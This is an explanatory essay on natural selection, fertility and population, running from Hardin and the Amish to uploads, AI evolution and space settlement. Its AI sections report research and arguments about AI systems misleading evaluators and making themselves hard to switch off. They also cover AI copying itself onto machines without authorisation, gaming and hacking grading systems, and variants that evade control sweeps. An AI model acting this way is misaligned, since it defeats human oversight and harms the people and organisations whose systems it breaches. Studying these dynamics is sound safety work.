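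Darwin thought selection could act on both creeds and instincts. A religion that forbade the pill would gain ground, because its followers would have the most children and most children adopt their parents' creed. He expected instincts to change much more slowly, over thousands of years. Animals have strong sexual instincts because sex leads to offspring, but contraception breaks that link. The people who most want children will then have the most, and if that wish is heritable, it will spread. Darwin feared it could become as intense as sexual desire is now, which he thought would destroy any prospect of general prosperity. But he also thought a much smaller change would be enough to keep the population going.

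The article appeared in the *Eugenics Review*, and Darwin expected even free countries to force the pill on some people. The argument about selection doesn't depend on this prediction, but it does assume, as Darwin acknowledged, that contraception reduces family size.

### Hardin's case against conscience

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) turned this into an argument for coercion. His example is a pasture that anyone may use. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the profit, but everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. The herdsmen therefore keep adding cows until they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought a welfare state created the same problem with children, because parents decide how many to have and everyone helps to support them.

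An appeal for restraint would make this worse in the long run. Suppose half of all couples heed it and have two children, while the other half ignore it and have three. If children behave as their parents did, the group that heeded the appeal shrinks to 40% of the next generation and to under 2% after ten generations. Hardin points out that the result is the same whether the attitude is passed on through genes or upbringing.

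Hardin's alternative was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His examples, taxes and parking meters, are much milder than China's later one-child policy. A limit that everyone had to obey would also stop the selection, since people without a conscience could no longer outbreed the others by ignoring it. In a 1969 reply to Hardin, Beryl Crowe doubted that people with different values would agree on such a limit, or that a state could enforce it if about a tenth of the population actively resisted.

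The argument's weakest assumption is that children behave as their parents did. If a third of the children whose parents ignored the appeal accepted it as adults, the unresponsive group would only replace itself, and the responsive group would grow. The drudges in the earlier example had the most offspring but lost their advantage in the same way, because their offspring did not reliably take after them.

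### The fishermen of Alanya

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom questioned Hardin's conclusion that users of a commons need coercion from above. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she disputed claims that only a powerful state or private ownership could save a shared resource. Dietz and Ostrom (2002) note in *The Drama of the Commons* that Hardin's logic depends on assumptions about what motivates the users and what rules they follow.

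One of Ostrom's best-known cases is the fishery at Alanya, on the Turkish coast. From about 1960, a growing number of boats crowded the best sites and cut off one another's fish. According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (2025), the fishermen took about 15 years to work out a solution. Every September they meet in a coffee house, list the boats and the named fishing sites, and draw lots for starting places. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, when the fish turn round, and then one site west every day, so everyone gets a turn at the best sites. In 1983, 37 boats shared 34 sites, so a few had to sit out each day.

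Kaivanto (2018) uses game theory to explain why crews can keep to such a lottery. Once the draw has assigned the sites, a crew does best by going to its own, provided the others do the same. Crews that break the rules face social pressure and sometimes threats of violence. The fishermen leave a copy of their agreement with the mayor and the local police, but the state doesn't run the system. Self-government can also fail, and Ostrom's failed cases include other fisheries in Turkey (Acheson, 2011).

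Reproduction would be harder to govern this way. A crew that finds someone else's net at its site knows at once who broke the rules, but an extra child harms no particular neighbour, and any burden it creates is spread across a country and several decades. Alanya's rules also mainly settle where people fish, which is less intimate than how many children they have. And while a crew that cheats does not produce more crews with the same habits, people who ignore a birth limit may raise a larger share of the next generation, which will decide whether to keep the limit.

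Still, small communities can strongly influence family size without a state. The ones that do so most successfully today keep their families large.

### Why fertility fell

Hardin wrote in 1968 that no prosperous population had kept its growth at zero for any length of time. Since then, births per woman have dropped below 2.1, the replacement level, in nearly all countries of the Americas, Europe, and southern and eastern Asia, as Thompson reports in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. In most of these countries nobody forced people to have fewer children.

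This looks odd for a species shaped by natural selection, since many people who can afford to raise six children have one or none. Darwin's account of instinct suggests an explanation, which biologists call a mismatch. People evolved desires that used to result in children, such as those for sex, status and the company of the children they already had. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children, and long education and careers make status easier to pursue with few children, so the same desires produce fewer births.

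Selection can continue despite a mismatch, and may even have more to act on. When nearly everyone who has sex has children, a weak desire for children makes little difference, but with contraception it can decide whether someone becomes a parent. Studies of Danish twins fit this idea. They found that the heritability of fertility, the fraction of its variation that comes from genetic differences, was close to zero before birth rates fell and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during the fall.

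### Will inherited fertility bring growth back?

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, asked how much difference this could make by 2100. They took the United Nations' population model and changed one assumption. In the original, once a country's fertility has finished falling, it fluctuates around a long-term average. In theirs, it changes according to a standard formula for selection on a heritable trait:

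change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here h² is the heritability, f is the number of children the average woman has, and θ is the size of the family the average child comes from. θ is larger than f because large families contribute more children to the average. For the earlier population of drudges with three offspring and idlers with one, f is 2 and θ is 2.5. Fertility rose by 0.5 because offspring were exactly like their parents, but with a heritability of 0.3 it would rise by only 0.15.

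Collins and Page assume a wider spread of family sizes, which makes the difference between θ and f always one child. At their heritability of 0.3, fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation, enough to take a country from 1.8 back to replacement in about 30 years. They project world fertility at the end of the century at 2.21 births per woman instead of 1.82, and world population in 2100 at 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

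The formula would add 0.3 children every generation forever, which can't be right. It also implies that fertility in rich countries should have been rising over the last half-century, and it wasn't. Collins and Page say that new technologies or ways of life, such as very attractive virtual reality, could delay the rebound. So far, births have fallen faster than the UN expected. In Thompson's example, UN demographers predicted 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, and there were 230,000.

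Arenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, argue that growth need not return even if high fertility runs in families. In the simplest version of their model, no child of low-fertility parents becomes a high-fertility adult. The population then shrinks in the long run if

daughters per high-fertility woman × share who keep high fertility < 1

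They also give an example in which daughters can move between the high- and low-fertility groups in either direction. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and low-fertility women 0.33. Of the daughters of high-fertility women, 80% have high fertility, as do 25% of the daughters of low-fertility women. These rates imply that the more fertile type can dominate a shrinking population. It settles at about three quarters of the total, which falls by about 1.3% per generation.

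High fertility may not stay high either. Arenberg and colleagues found that fertility had fallen in 46 of 48 mostly poorer countries. In India, they grouped women by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a city, and fertility had fallen in all 16 groups. Selection depends on a lasting difference in fertility, but the difference could disappear if fertility falls fastest in the most fertile groups.

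### The Amish and the Haredim

A few religious groups have kept much higher birth rates than their neighbours. One is the Amish, Christians who live mainly in rural North America and limit their use of modern technology. According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*, there were about 421,200 Amish in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as adults.

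The college says that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years, though its growth since 2017 implies about 22 years. Growth was once faster, as *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* gives figures of about 5,000 in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013, which means the population doubled about every 16 years.

The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are a much larger group. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) puts their number in Israel at 1.45 million, or 14.3% of the population, growing at about 4.2% a year. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2025) identifies Haredim differently, partly by where they live and went to school, and counts 1.31 million. Some Haredim leave the community, and Cahaner and Malach note that most of the men the army counts as Haredi recruits no longer consider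 themselves ultra-Orthodox.

Haredi women in Israel had an average of 6.5 children each in 2021–2023, down from 7.5 twenty years earlier, while other Jewish women had 2.2. The Taub Center's *Israel 2025* (2025) projects that the Haredi figure will fall to 4.3 by the end of the 2030s, based on women now in their twenties. Regev and Miletzky attribute the decline partly to the cost of living and to women taking more demanding jobs. Long-range forecasts of the Haredi share of Israel's population therefore vary. Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* reports a forecast of nearly a quarter by 2050, while All Israel News reports one of 20% to 22% by 2065.

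The group's growth may also depend on its remaining a minority. About half of Haredi men have jobs, and many of the others study religious texts with state support. Haredi households pay on average a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households. These arrangements would be harder to finance if Haredim made up 40% of the country instead of 14%, so they might have to change how they live, and perhaps how many children they have.

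### How leaving slows a takeover

Suppose 421,200 Amish live among 380 million other people, roughly the population of the United States and Canada. Amish couples have five children, and everyone else, including people who leave the Amish, has just enough children to replace themselves. A generation takes 25 years. If nobody left, the Amish would multiply 2.5-fold each generation. If 15% of each generation left, they would multiply 2.5 × 0.85 = 2.125-fold, or grow about 3% a year, which is close to their actual growth.

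| Share of children who leave | Growth per generation | Years to reach 10% of the population | Years to reach 50% | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5-fold | 125 | 185 | 100% |
| 15% | 2.125-fold | 155 | 240 | 75% |
| 40% | 1.5-fold | 300 | never | 33% |
| 60% | none | never | never | 0% |

People who leave the Amish join the majority, which delays the takeover and limits how far it can go. The more the Amish multiply, the more new members the majority gains. If 15% left, the Amish would level off at three quarters of the population, even with unlimited land and no change in anyone's way of life.

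The result is more sensitive to family size than to moderate rates of leaving. If Amish couples had three children instead of five and 15% still left, the Amish would need about 875 years to become half of the population. If they still had five children but everyone else's numbers shrank by a fifth each generation, they would need about 185 years.

Leaving might also become rarer. If a tendency to stay runs in families, each generation tends to be more inclined to stay than the last, because its parents are the people who didn't leave. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* reports that Amish retention has risen over the past hundred years, which is consistent with this but could have other causes.

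### Hanson's forecast

Robin Hanson, who made the early argument about space settlers, has also applied selection to falling fertility. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, he calculated that if humanity halved every two generations, it would take about 1,600 years to die out. He thinks it more likely that selection will favour groups that combine large families with insularity, keeping their young people away from the culture that would persuade them to have fewer children. High fertility alone isn't enough, since a group can lose its extra children to its neighbours.

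In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, a more recent Overcoming Bias post, Hanson predicts that world population will soon fall fast. Unless advanced AI or an end to ageing comes first, he expects the economy to shrink and innovation to slow with it. Rejecting modern technology would then put the Amish at less of a disadvantage. Hanson thinks that Amish-like groups are the most likely to repopulate the world, and that people who value parts of today's culture should start working out how to make those parts acceptable to such groups.

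A reader of the post replied that small rural communities can't grow indefinitely. In the projection above, there would be about 570 million Amish by the time they made up half of the population. They would probably run short of farmland long before that, and moving to cities would expose them to the culture they had avoided. The Haredim show that large families are possible in cities, but their internet use rose from 28% to 69% in about 16 years, while their fertility fell. Jabberwocking's *I don't think the Amish are the future of America* bluntly attributes high fertility in these groups to keeping women at home and poorly educated. If so, their fertility may fall if girls get better schooling.

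The economist Bryan Caplan expects a rebound even without insular groups. In Bet On It's *Natalism and Liberalism*, he argues that because fertility is heritable, low fertility is unlikely to last more than a few centuries. The philosopher Michael Huemer is less sure that enough people carry genes for really wanting many children. Hanson, also doubtful, asks in Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?* why selection didn't reverse the fertility declines of ancient Greece and Rome, or the modern one, which has lasted for centuries. One of the two researchers behind the heritability projection replied that anyone who expects a permanent decline must explain how culture can keep cancelling an effect that builds up with every generation. New ways of life would have to keep appearing that discourage even the people who resisted the earlier ones from having children. Recent history makes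 that seem possible for a century or two, but it is hard to be confident about a thousand years.

### How farming spread

Farming may have replaced foraging because it supported more people. Assadi argues that farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers could support larger populations and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were also more malnourished and more prone to disease, so Assadi thinks most people would probably have rejected the change if they could have chosen for everyone, but Stone Age societies had no means of coordinating across continents.

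Suppose a valley can feed either 100 tall, healthy foragers or 2,000 shorter, less healthy farmers. The foragers may prefer their old life, but they can't keep the valley if a few hundred farmers want it. The spread of farming displaced foragers because land was limited, whereas the Amish have so far grown without pushing anyone out.

Assadi calls this only "at least a plausible interpretation" of the evidence. Archaeologists have long disagreed about how much farming spread because farmers migrated and how much because foragers copied them. Foragers who took up farming under threat fit Assadi's account, but those who simply wanted a more reliable food supply did choose it, at least for themselves. The evidence on health is also hard to interpret, because signs of disease in a skeleton may mean that the person lived long enough for the disease to mark the bones.

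Farming had thousands of years to spread. Today, Assadi suggests, technology changes so fast that a practice may stop giving a group an advantage before that group can take over. The Amish would need their advantage to last for nearly ten generations, and ten generations ago hardly anyone had seen a railway. If technological change slows or stops, selection between ways of life may again have time to take effect.

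## Does the logic apply to copyable minds and AI systems?

At their present pace, the Amish would need nearly ten generations of about 25 years each to become half of the population around them. Software could multiply much faster because copies don't need time to grow up. If a computer could run a detailed enough copy of someone's brain, anyone with a second computer could make another copy, already adult and fully trained, in about the time it takes to copy a file. Nobody can do this yet. Bostrom calls such a copy an upload, and much of his worry about fast multipliers comes from the possibility that uploads would outgrow their resources, as Malthus argued human populations tend to do.

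### From fast copying to subsistence wages

Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less. Copying would also remove the main weakness in the argument about human families, which is that children don't always share their parents' desire for a large family. Some Amish children leave the community, and people from large families often have small ones, but an upload's copy starts out with the same memories and wishes as the original, including any wish to make as many copies as possible.

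Suppose everyone alive uploads, and one person in a million then makes copies without limit while the rest make none. If the copiers double every week, they will match everyone else in number after 20 weeks. Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would behave like this if they could. Checking every copy for errors would not prevent this, because it only stops accidental new variants, and the eager copiers are there from the start. Uploads would also keep changing as they learned, added abilities or exchanged parts with one another.

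Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, as it has for two centuries. Suppose uploads start with an average income a thousand times the cost of running one, their number doubles every week, and the economy doubles every month, hundreds of times faster than today's. Average income would still fall about tenfold a month and reach the running cost in about three months. Bostrom adds that a welfare programme guaranteeing every upload a minimum income, with no limit on copying, would very quickly go bankrupt.

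Each copy needs a computer, so the population can't outgrow the supply of hardware for long. But as long as a copy can earn more than its electricity and hardware cost, someone who wants more copies can afford to make one. Copying therefore continues until wages fall to that cost, which is the subsistence limit for an upload. This conclusion holds most firmly for wages, since an upload that owned hardware could live well on the rent while it kept the property. The conclusion also depends on nobody limiting the right to copy, as Bostrom acknowledges.

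### Outsourcers and drudges

Bostrom fears the loss of consciousness more than poverty. In the scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate uploaded minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload first rents a module for arithmetic, later one for putting its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to run its life. Uploads that rent modules gradually outcompete those that insist on doing everything themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans. The result could be an economy far richer and more intricate than ours in which nobody feels anything. Bostrom compares its inhabitants to companies, which people dissolve without guilt because they don't think a company has feelings.

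Each step towards this could look like a good trade. *Ems evolve* (2017) describes someone who gives up a millionth of what they care about in exchange for twice as much of the rest. Someone who keeps accepting such offers may end up with very little of their original self.

The scenario assumes that modules from many minds can work together better than the parts of one mind do. Bostrom admits this may be wrong. If a mathematics module has to fit a particular language module, and both have to fit a particular executive module, the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no reason to count on that, because human minds may be the best design only for human neurons.

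In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the winners remain conscious but spend their lives on repetitive work. Bostrom doubts that music and jokes would survive as advertisements, as the peacock's tail does. Animals make many of their displays to attract mates, and copies don't need mates. An auditing firm could also inspect a mind directly, so the mind wouldn't need displays to prove its quality. Any displays that did survive might not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed in potlatch ceremonies by publicly destroying their own wealth.

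Constant work need not be miserable, though. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of Bostrom's later book on AI, notes that selection would probably favour uploads that like working and that uploads would not suffer from injuries. How happy they were might depend on whether happiness made them work harder.

### Copies that act as one organism

Hanson described a world like this in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation, or upload. He assumes that ems arrive before any other AI of human ability and that markets stay competitive. Employers want copies of the best workers, so most ems descend from perhaps a few hundred people. Wages fall to near subsistence, ems work most of the time, and many copies exist for only a few hours to finish one task. Hanson is much less gloomy than Bostrom because, he argues, most people in history lived near subsistence and still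 found life worth living, and ems would have comfortable virtual surroundings without hunger or disease.

In Bostrom's account, variants spread because they want copies of themselves, whereas in Hanson's they spread because others will pay to copy them, whether or not the variants care about having descendants.

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers selection among copies of the same person. People are far less productive when they are tired, bored or distracted. An upload's owner could save its state at regular intervals and find the moment when it worked best. The owner could then start a fresh copy from that moment for each short task and delete it afterwards. If an upload's best hour is twice as productive as its average hour, this doubles the output from the same computers.

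A copy of an upload may not want its owner to delete it. If it objects, the owner has to overpower it or leave it running, and both take resources. Shulman therefore expects competition to favour groups of copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He calls them superorganisms, a term biologists use for insect colonies.

Such a group would solve internal competition much as animals do by starting from a single cell. Restarting from one saved state discards any rebellious ideas the last copies developed. The group then becomes the unit that multiplies, and its members have little reason to outbreed one another. Shulman thinks this could help solve global coordination problems, but warns that such well-organised groups would be better able to override everyone else's values.

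### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Today's AI systems are as easy to copy as uploads would be. A company stores a trained model as a file and can run thousands of copies at once. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that such systems already meet Lewontin's three conditions or soon will. They vary, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. They inherit traits, because developers build new versions from old ones, and even a model trained from scratch reuses designs and data that worked before. They spread at different rates, because people copy systems that are, or seem, useful.

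Hendrycks illustrates this with web browsers. Internet Explorer once dominated, and Microsoft made it hard to remove, but users left it because so many websites no longer worked in it. Microsoft now promotes a browser built on the same technology as its rival Chrome. Chrome's code spread because users and competitors copied it, not because Chrome copied itself. But this kind of selection did not make browsers seek power, so Hendrycks needs a further argument that it would make AI systems do so.

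Hendrycks argues that an AI with fewer scruples has more options. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is safe and profitable. It will do better on average, so its owner will expand and others will imitate it. Systems that make themselves hard to switch off, or that mislead the people who evaluate them, gain an advantage in the same way. He calls such systems selfish because of their behavior, as Dawkins did with genes, without claiming that they have selfish feelings. He also expects AI generations to become very short eventually, perhaps with many passing in a few minutes.

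The argument's weak point is the assumption that cheating is "safe and profitable". If courts and customers punish a cheating company heavily enough, selection favours the scrupulous AI. Hendrycks thinks that competition between companies and between countries will keep the punishment too light.

### Does it matter that people do the selecting?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this tells us much about the systems' character. Poodles meet the conditions too, yet breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and they kill dogs that attack people or prevent those dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of relying on two meanings of natural selection. They say he uses the minimal one to show that selection applies to AI, but bases his prediction of selfishness on selection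 in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed.

Boudry and Friederich consider an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, since most choose their own mates. AI systems qualify easily because people decide which ones to build, release and discard. People at OpenAI made those decisions for GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. An AI system would become feral, in this sense, if it began to copy itself without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that a population of advanced feral AIs, competing for computers and money, could be a grave danger.

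They point out that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since people also breed fighting dogs. Competition doesn't always make a product more dangerous, either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. But plane crashes are obvious to passengers, whereas an AI system has so many uses that nobody can list the ways it might fail, and its inner workings are largely opaque even to its developers.

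Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders have always worked with limited knowledge. For most of history they knew nothing about genes, and their new potato varieties sometimes turned out to be poisonous. This comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because breeders can select only for traits they can observe. They soon discover that a potato is poisonous because it makes the taster ill, but an intelligent system might behave well only while someone is testing it. Boudry and Friederich object that a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so such hiding can't explain how selfishness evolves.

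### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on evolvable AI in *PNAS*. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by natural selection. It distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment that no one controls.

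Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, uses a language model to produce an altered version, and tests that version to decide whether to keep it. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the tests, so people still determine which programs leave descendants.

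They also disagree about how safe breeding is. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that while farmers bred animals for traits unrelated to whether people could control them, developers are breeding AI for intelligence, which a system would need to escape control. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster and no harder to control. But a chess program only plays chess, and *The Selfish Machine?* itself says that such programs have no conception of what they are or how they affect the world, so they are a poor guide to systems that can write software, use the internet and reason about their own situation.

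Boudry is more persuasive about how many people do the selecting. Anyone can modify and redistribute a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces. Müller and his co-authors think this makes AI less like husbandry and more like ecology. Boudry replies that medieval farmers also bred crops without central direction, and that thousands of breeders with different tastes should produce many kinds of AI, not one selfish kind. His argument works as long as their tastes differ. If many of them want whatever holds users' attention longest or spreads most widely online, they are all selecting for something close to the multiplication rate, and the result would be much the same as if nobody were choosing.

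### Must control be perfect?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to keep centralised control over AI reproduction. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think this control "needs to be absolute and complete". They reason that a partial barrier selects for whatever gets past it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose feral AIs exist, and defenders destroy 99% of ordinary copies in each sweep but only 90% of an evasive type. Each sweep increases the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies tenfold. If the evasive type starts at one in a million, it makes up half of the survivors after six sweeps. If the defenders improve and destroy 99.9% of ordinary copies but still only 90% of evasive ones, this takes three sweeps.

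But the evasive type's share can rise even as its numbers fall. If each survivor makes fewer than nine new copies between sweeps, even this type eventually dies out. Control can therefore succeed without being perfect, as long as it destroys every variant, including those that have not appeared yet, faster than that variant can replace its losses. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) uses smallpox, the only human disease eradicated so far, to show how rarely eradication succeeds. Vaccination never reached everyone, but smallpox spread slowly enough for health workers to contain outbreaks, and it did not evolve a way round the vaccine. Software that copied itself in seconds and kept changing would leave defenders much less room for error.

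### Worms, and AI that copies itself

Software that copies itself without permission has existed for decades. Computer viruses attach themselves to other files, and worms spread from machine to machine on their own. Boudry considers such malware the closest analogue to feral AI and finds its record fairly reassuring. Some viruses alter their code to avoid detection, but defenders have always caught up before the damage became catastrophic.

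Defenders don't always stop the spread in time, though. In January 2003 the Slammer worm reached most of the machines it could infect within about ten minutes. It ran out of new machines to infect because it could exploit only one flaw, which many owners had already fixed. Boudry and Friederich classify most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they copy themselves without varying. Once a defence works against a worm, it usually keeps working until a human programmer writes a new worm. An AI system that could find new flaws for itself would not need the programmer, which is an important limit of the precedent. Boudry points out that defenders would have AI too, and expects tame systems to hunt down feral ones.

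Boudry repeated his case in a letter to *PNAS*, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that AI systems can already copy themselves. They cite two papers. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) found that AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026) found that they copied themselves onto other machines without authorisation. These results weaken one of Boudry's defences by showing that AI systems can reproduce without human help, at least under test conditions.

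Copyable AI systems are not yet evolving, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge. Exact copies of one model all have the same multiplication rate, so selection cannot favor one over another. For a population to evolve, copies would have to differ in ways that they pass on to their own copies. They would also have to find computers to run on, generation after generation, without anyone shutting them down.

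The reply relies heavily on precaution. Müller and colleagues argue that when experts' estimates include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst of them. This may be a good reason for cheap safeguards, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is. They also offer the agreement between their own "intuition" and that of Hendrycks as part of their evidence, although their title calls the threat "too grave to be left to intuition".

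Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, try to replace intuition with a checklist. They would examine the whole system around a model for five properties:

- It can create new running copies without human help.
- Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, merging or further training.
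- Something selects among the variants, such as rewards, market success or evading detection.
- The system can reach the outside world, for example through a browser, a cloud account or a robot.

A classic computer worm has the first and last of these but little variation. The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but people decide when it runs and what it can reach. The worrying case is a system with all five. Rana and Singh would require developers of powerful agents to record each system's ancestry and test that it can be shut down before release. They would also forbid the release of any agent that could acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself unsupervised. These are sensible requirements for a company that cooperates, but they would do less to stop someone who downloads a model and ignores the rules.

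### When AI systems design their successors

Selection might produce deception even while people keep full control of the computers. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris models programs that design their own successors. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people decide to give its successors. People can refuse to run a design, but they can't choose what a program proposes. Since one redesign may change almost everything, Harris represents the process as an endlessly branching tree in which no design appears twice.

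Fitness need not rise in this model. If each program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness can fall to zero. A program that does very well now may also have its line overtaken later. Suppose program A wins three units of computing power for its successors, but they and all later generations only replace themselves. Program B wins one unit, but its successors double their computing power every generation. After three generations, A's line has three units and B's has four, and the ratio between them doubles every generation after that. Harris calls a line's long-run average growth factor its lineage exponent. A line whose exponent is below the whole population's eventually shrinks to a negligible share.

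Harris adds a condition called locking to show that fitness must rise. Every program must have at least some minimum chance, however small, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. Suppose a program doubles its computing power each generation. Locked copies make up 5% of its successors, and the other 95% are poor designs that only replace themselves. Five generations later, the locked copies outnumber the rest. If fitness also has a ceiling, average fitness approaches the highest level that any design in the tree can reach. The best variant takes over only if enough of its copies breed true, and the drudges failed to meet this requirement when too many of their offspring were idlers.

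In this model, a program's fitness is just its ability to win computing power. If people award that power by their own judgement, and misleading them raises a program's score, evolution selects for deception as well as ability. Suppose an honest program gets 8 units for its ability and an equally able deceptive one gets 10. After 20 generations, the deceptive program's line has grown about 87 times as much as the honest one's. This answers the objection that deception presupposes selfishness, because deception can spread without either program wanting anything, as long as the evaluator sometimes rewards the wrong answer.

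Boudry would reply that companies retrain their AI systems when they catch them deceiving. Harris's model leaves this out because it keeps each program's fitness fixed, as if the evaluators never learned. If they got better at spotting deception, its fitness bonus would shrink, but the remaining deception would be of the kinds they still couldn't spot.

Harris suggests awarding programs computing power for performing well on a well-defined task rather than for impressing people. That would help only if the programs could not tamper with the scoring. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite an evaluation at OpenAI involving about 1,200 AI agents. Much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or interfering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into the computers of another company, Hugging Face.

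### When helping humans pays

Lo and Zhao ask whether selection could favour AI that helps people. At first sight it shouldn't, because a system that spends resources on people has less left for copying itself. If people prosper as a result, competitors that don't help them benefit just as much.

Their answer depends on failures that hit many copies at once. Copies of one model share the same weights and often the same data centres, so one flaw or power cut can disable them all. If people then restore mainly the copies that have been helpful, helping puts a lineage at a slight disadvantage in normal times but allows it to survive these failures.

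Let p be the chance of a shared failure in each generation, and c the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. After a failure, people restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. Let k be the AI's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. If people offer no other rewards and s is more than a half, selection favours helping in this share of cases:

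p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + k)/(2s − 1)

A result below 0 means no helping, and a result above 1 means constant helping. Suppose a shared failure occurs in one generation out of ten and helping uses up a fifth of a copy's resources.

| Helpful copies that people restore | AI's ability to restore itself, relative to people's | Share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 0% | 20% |
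| 100% | 30% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 5% |
| 80% | 20% | 0% |

In the top row, a lineage that never helps disappears at the first failure, because nobody restores it. Always helping lets a lineage survive but slows its growth in every normal generation. Over ten generations with one failure, a lineage that helps half the time ends up about 44% larger than one that always helps.

The other rows show how easily the effect disappears. When people make mistakes, selfish copies get some of the insurance without helping. When AI can repair itself, it needs less insurance. The effect is also weaker when failures are rare. If they happened in only one generation out of fifty, even perfect judgement by people would support helping just 10% of the time.

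Rewards in normal times can do more. If people also give the copies they favour a reward worth a fraction B of a copy's normal output, selection favours constant helping when

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

If people are 80% accurate and helping reduces their output by the same amount, the reward must be worth a third of normal output. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, the standard condition for altruism between relatives, with accuracy replacing relatedness.

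The model assumes that copies in a lineage decide independently whether to help, which is doubtful when they share the same weights. If they all acted alike in each generation, a mixture would no longer be best, and selection would usually favour either always helping or never helping. No one has measured the costs and failure rates, so the table only illustrates the mechanism.

People may also stop working out which systems have been helpful, because this takes effort and everyone shares the benefit, so those who leave it to others do better. A growing AI population would also spread the available human help more thinly. Penalties have to be strong enough that selfishness brings no advantage, but if they are too strong, a lineage gains more by appearing helpful or evading control than by helping. If people enforce good behaviour for a time and then lift the restrictions, the behaviour erodes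 unless something else continues to reward it.

Selection may also favour AI that helps people, but too little for them to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI activity makes the human population grow, selfish activity makes it shrink, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. If AI can grow without people, a shrinking human population has less help to offer, so AI gains less by helping it, and the decline can reinforce itself. If AI can't restore itself, a human decline leaves AI exposed to the next failure, and under the model's assumptions AI can't drive the human population to zero.

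## Would the fastest settlers take over in space, and could others keep pace?

People, uploads and AI systems all need matter and energy, and almost all of both lies far from Earth. If a lineage begins to spread among the stars, its share of these resources will depend on both how fast it multiplies and how soon it reaches new territory, as was the case with the cane toads. Robin Hanson worked out in 1998 what kind of settler would lead such an expansion, and later writers have mostly disputed one or another of his assumptions.

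### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed lands at an empty oasis and grows into a colony by turning local material into whatever it needs to build more seeds. The colony later launches these seeds towards oases further out, and some break down or hit dust on the way. The first seed to land at an oasis keeps it, because nobody can enforce a claim to a place they have not reached when rivals are approaching it at a large fraction of the speed of light.

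A colony can vary how long it grows before launching, how far its seeds fly, and how fast and tough they are. Let x be the length of a flight and T the time from one landing to the next, so that the lineage advances at the speed x/T. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the flight, it leaves N/A successors. At a stable leading edge, colonies use the strategy with

the largest x/T for which N/A ≥ 1

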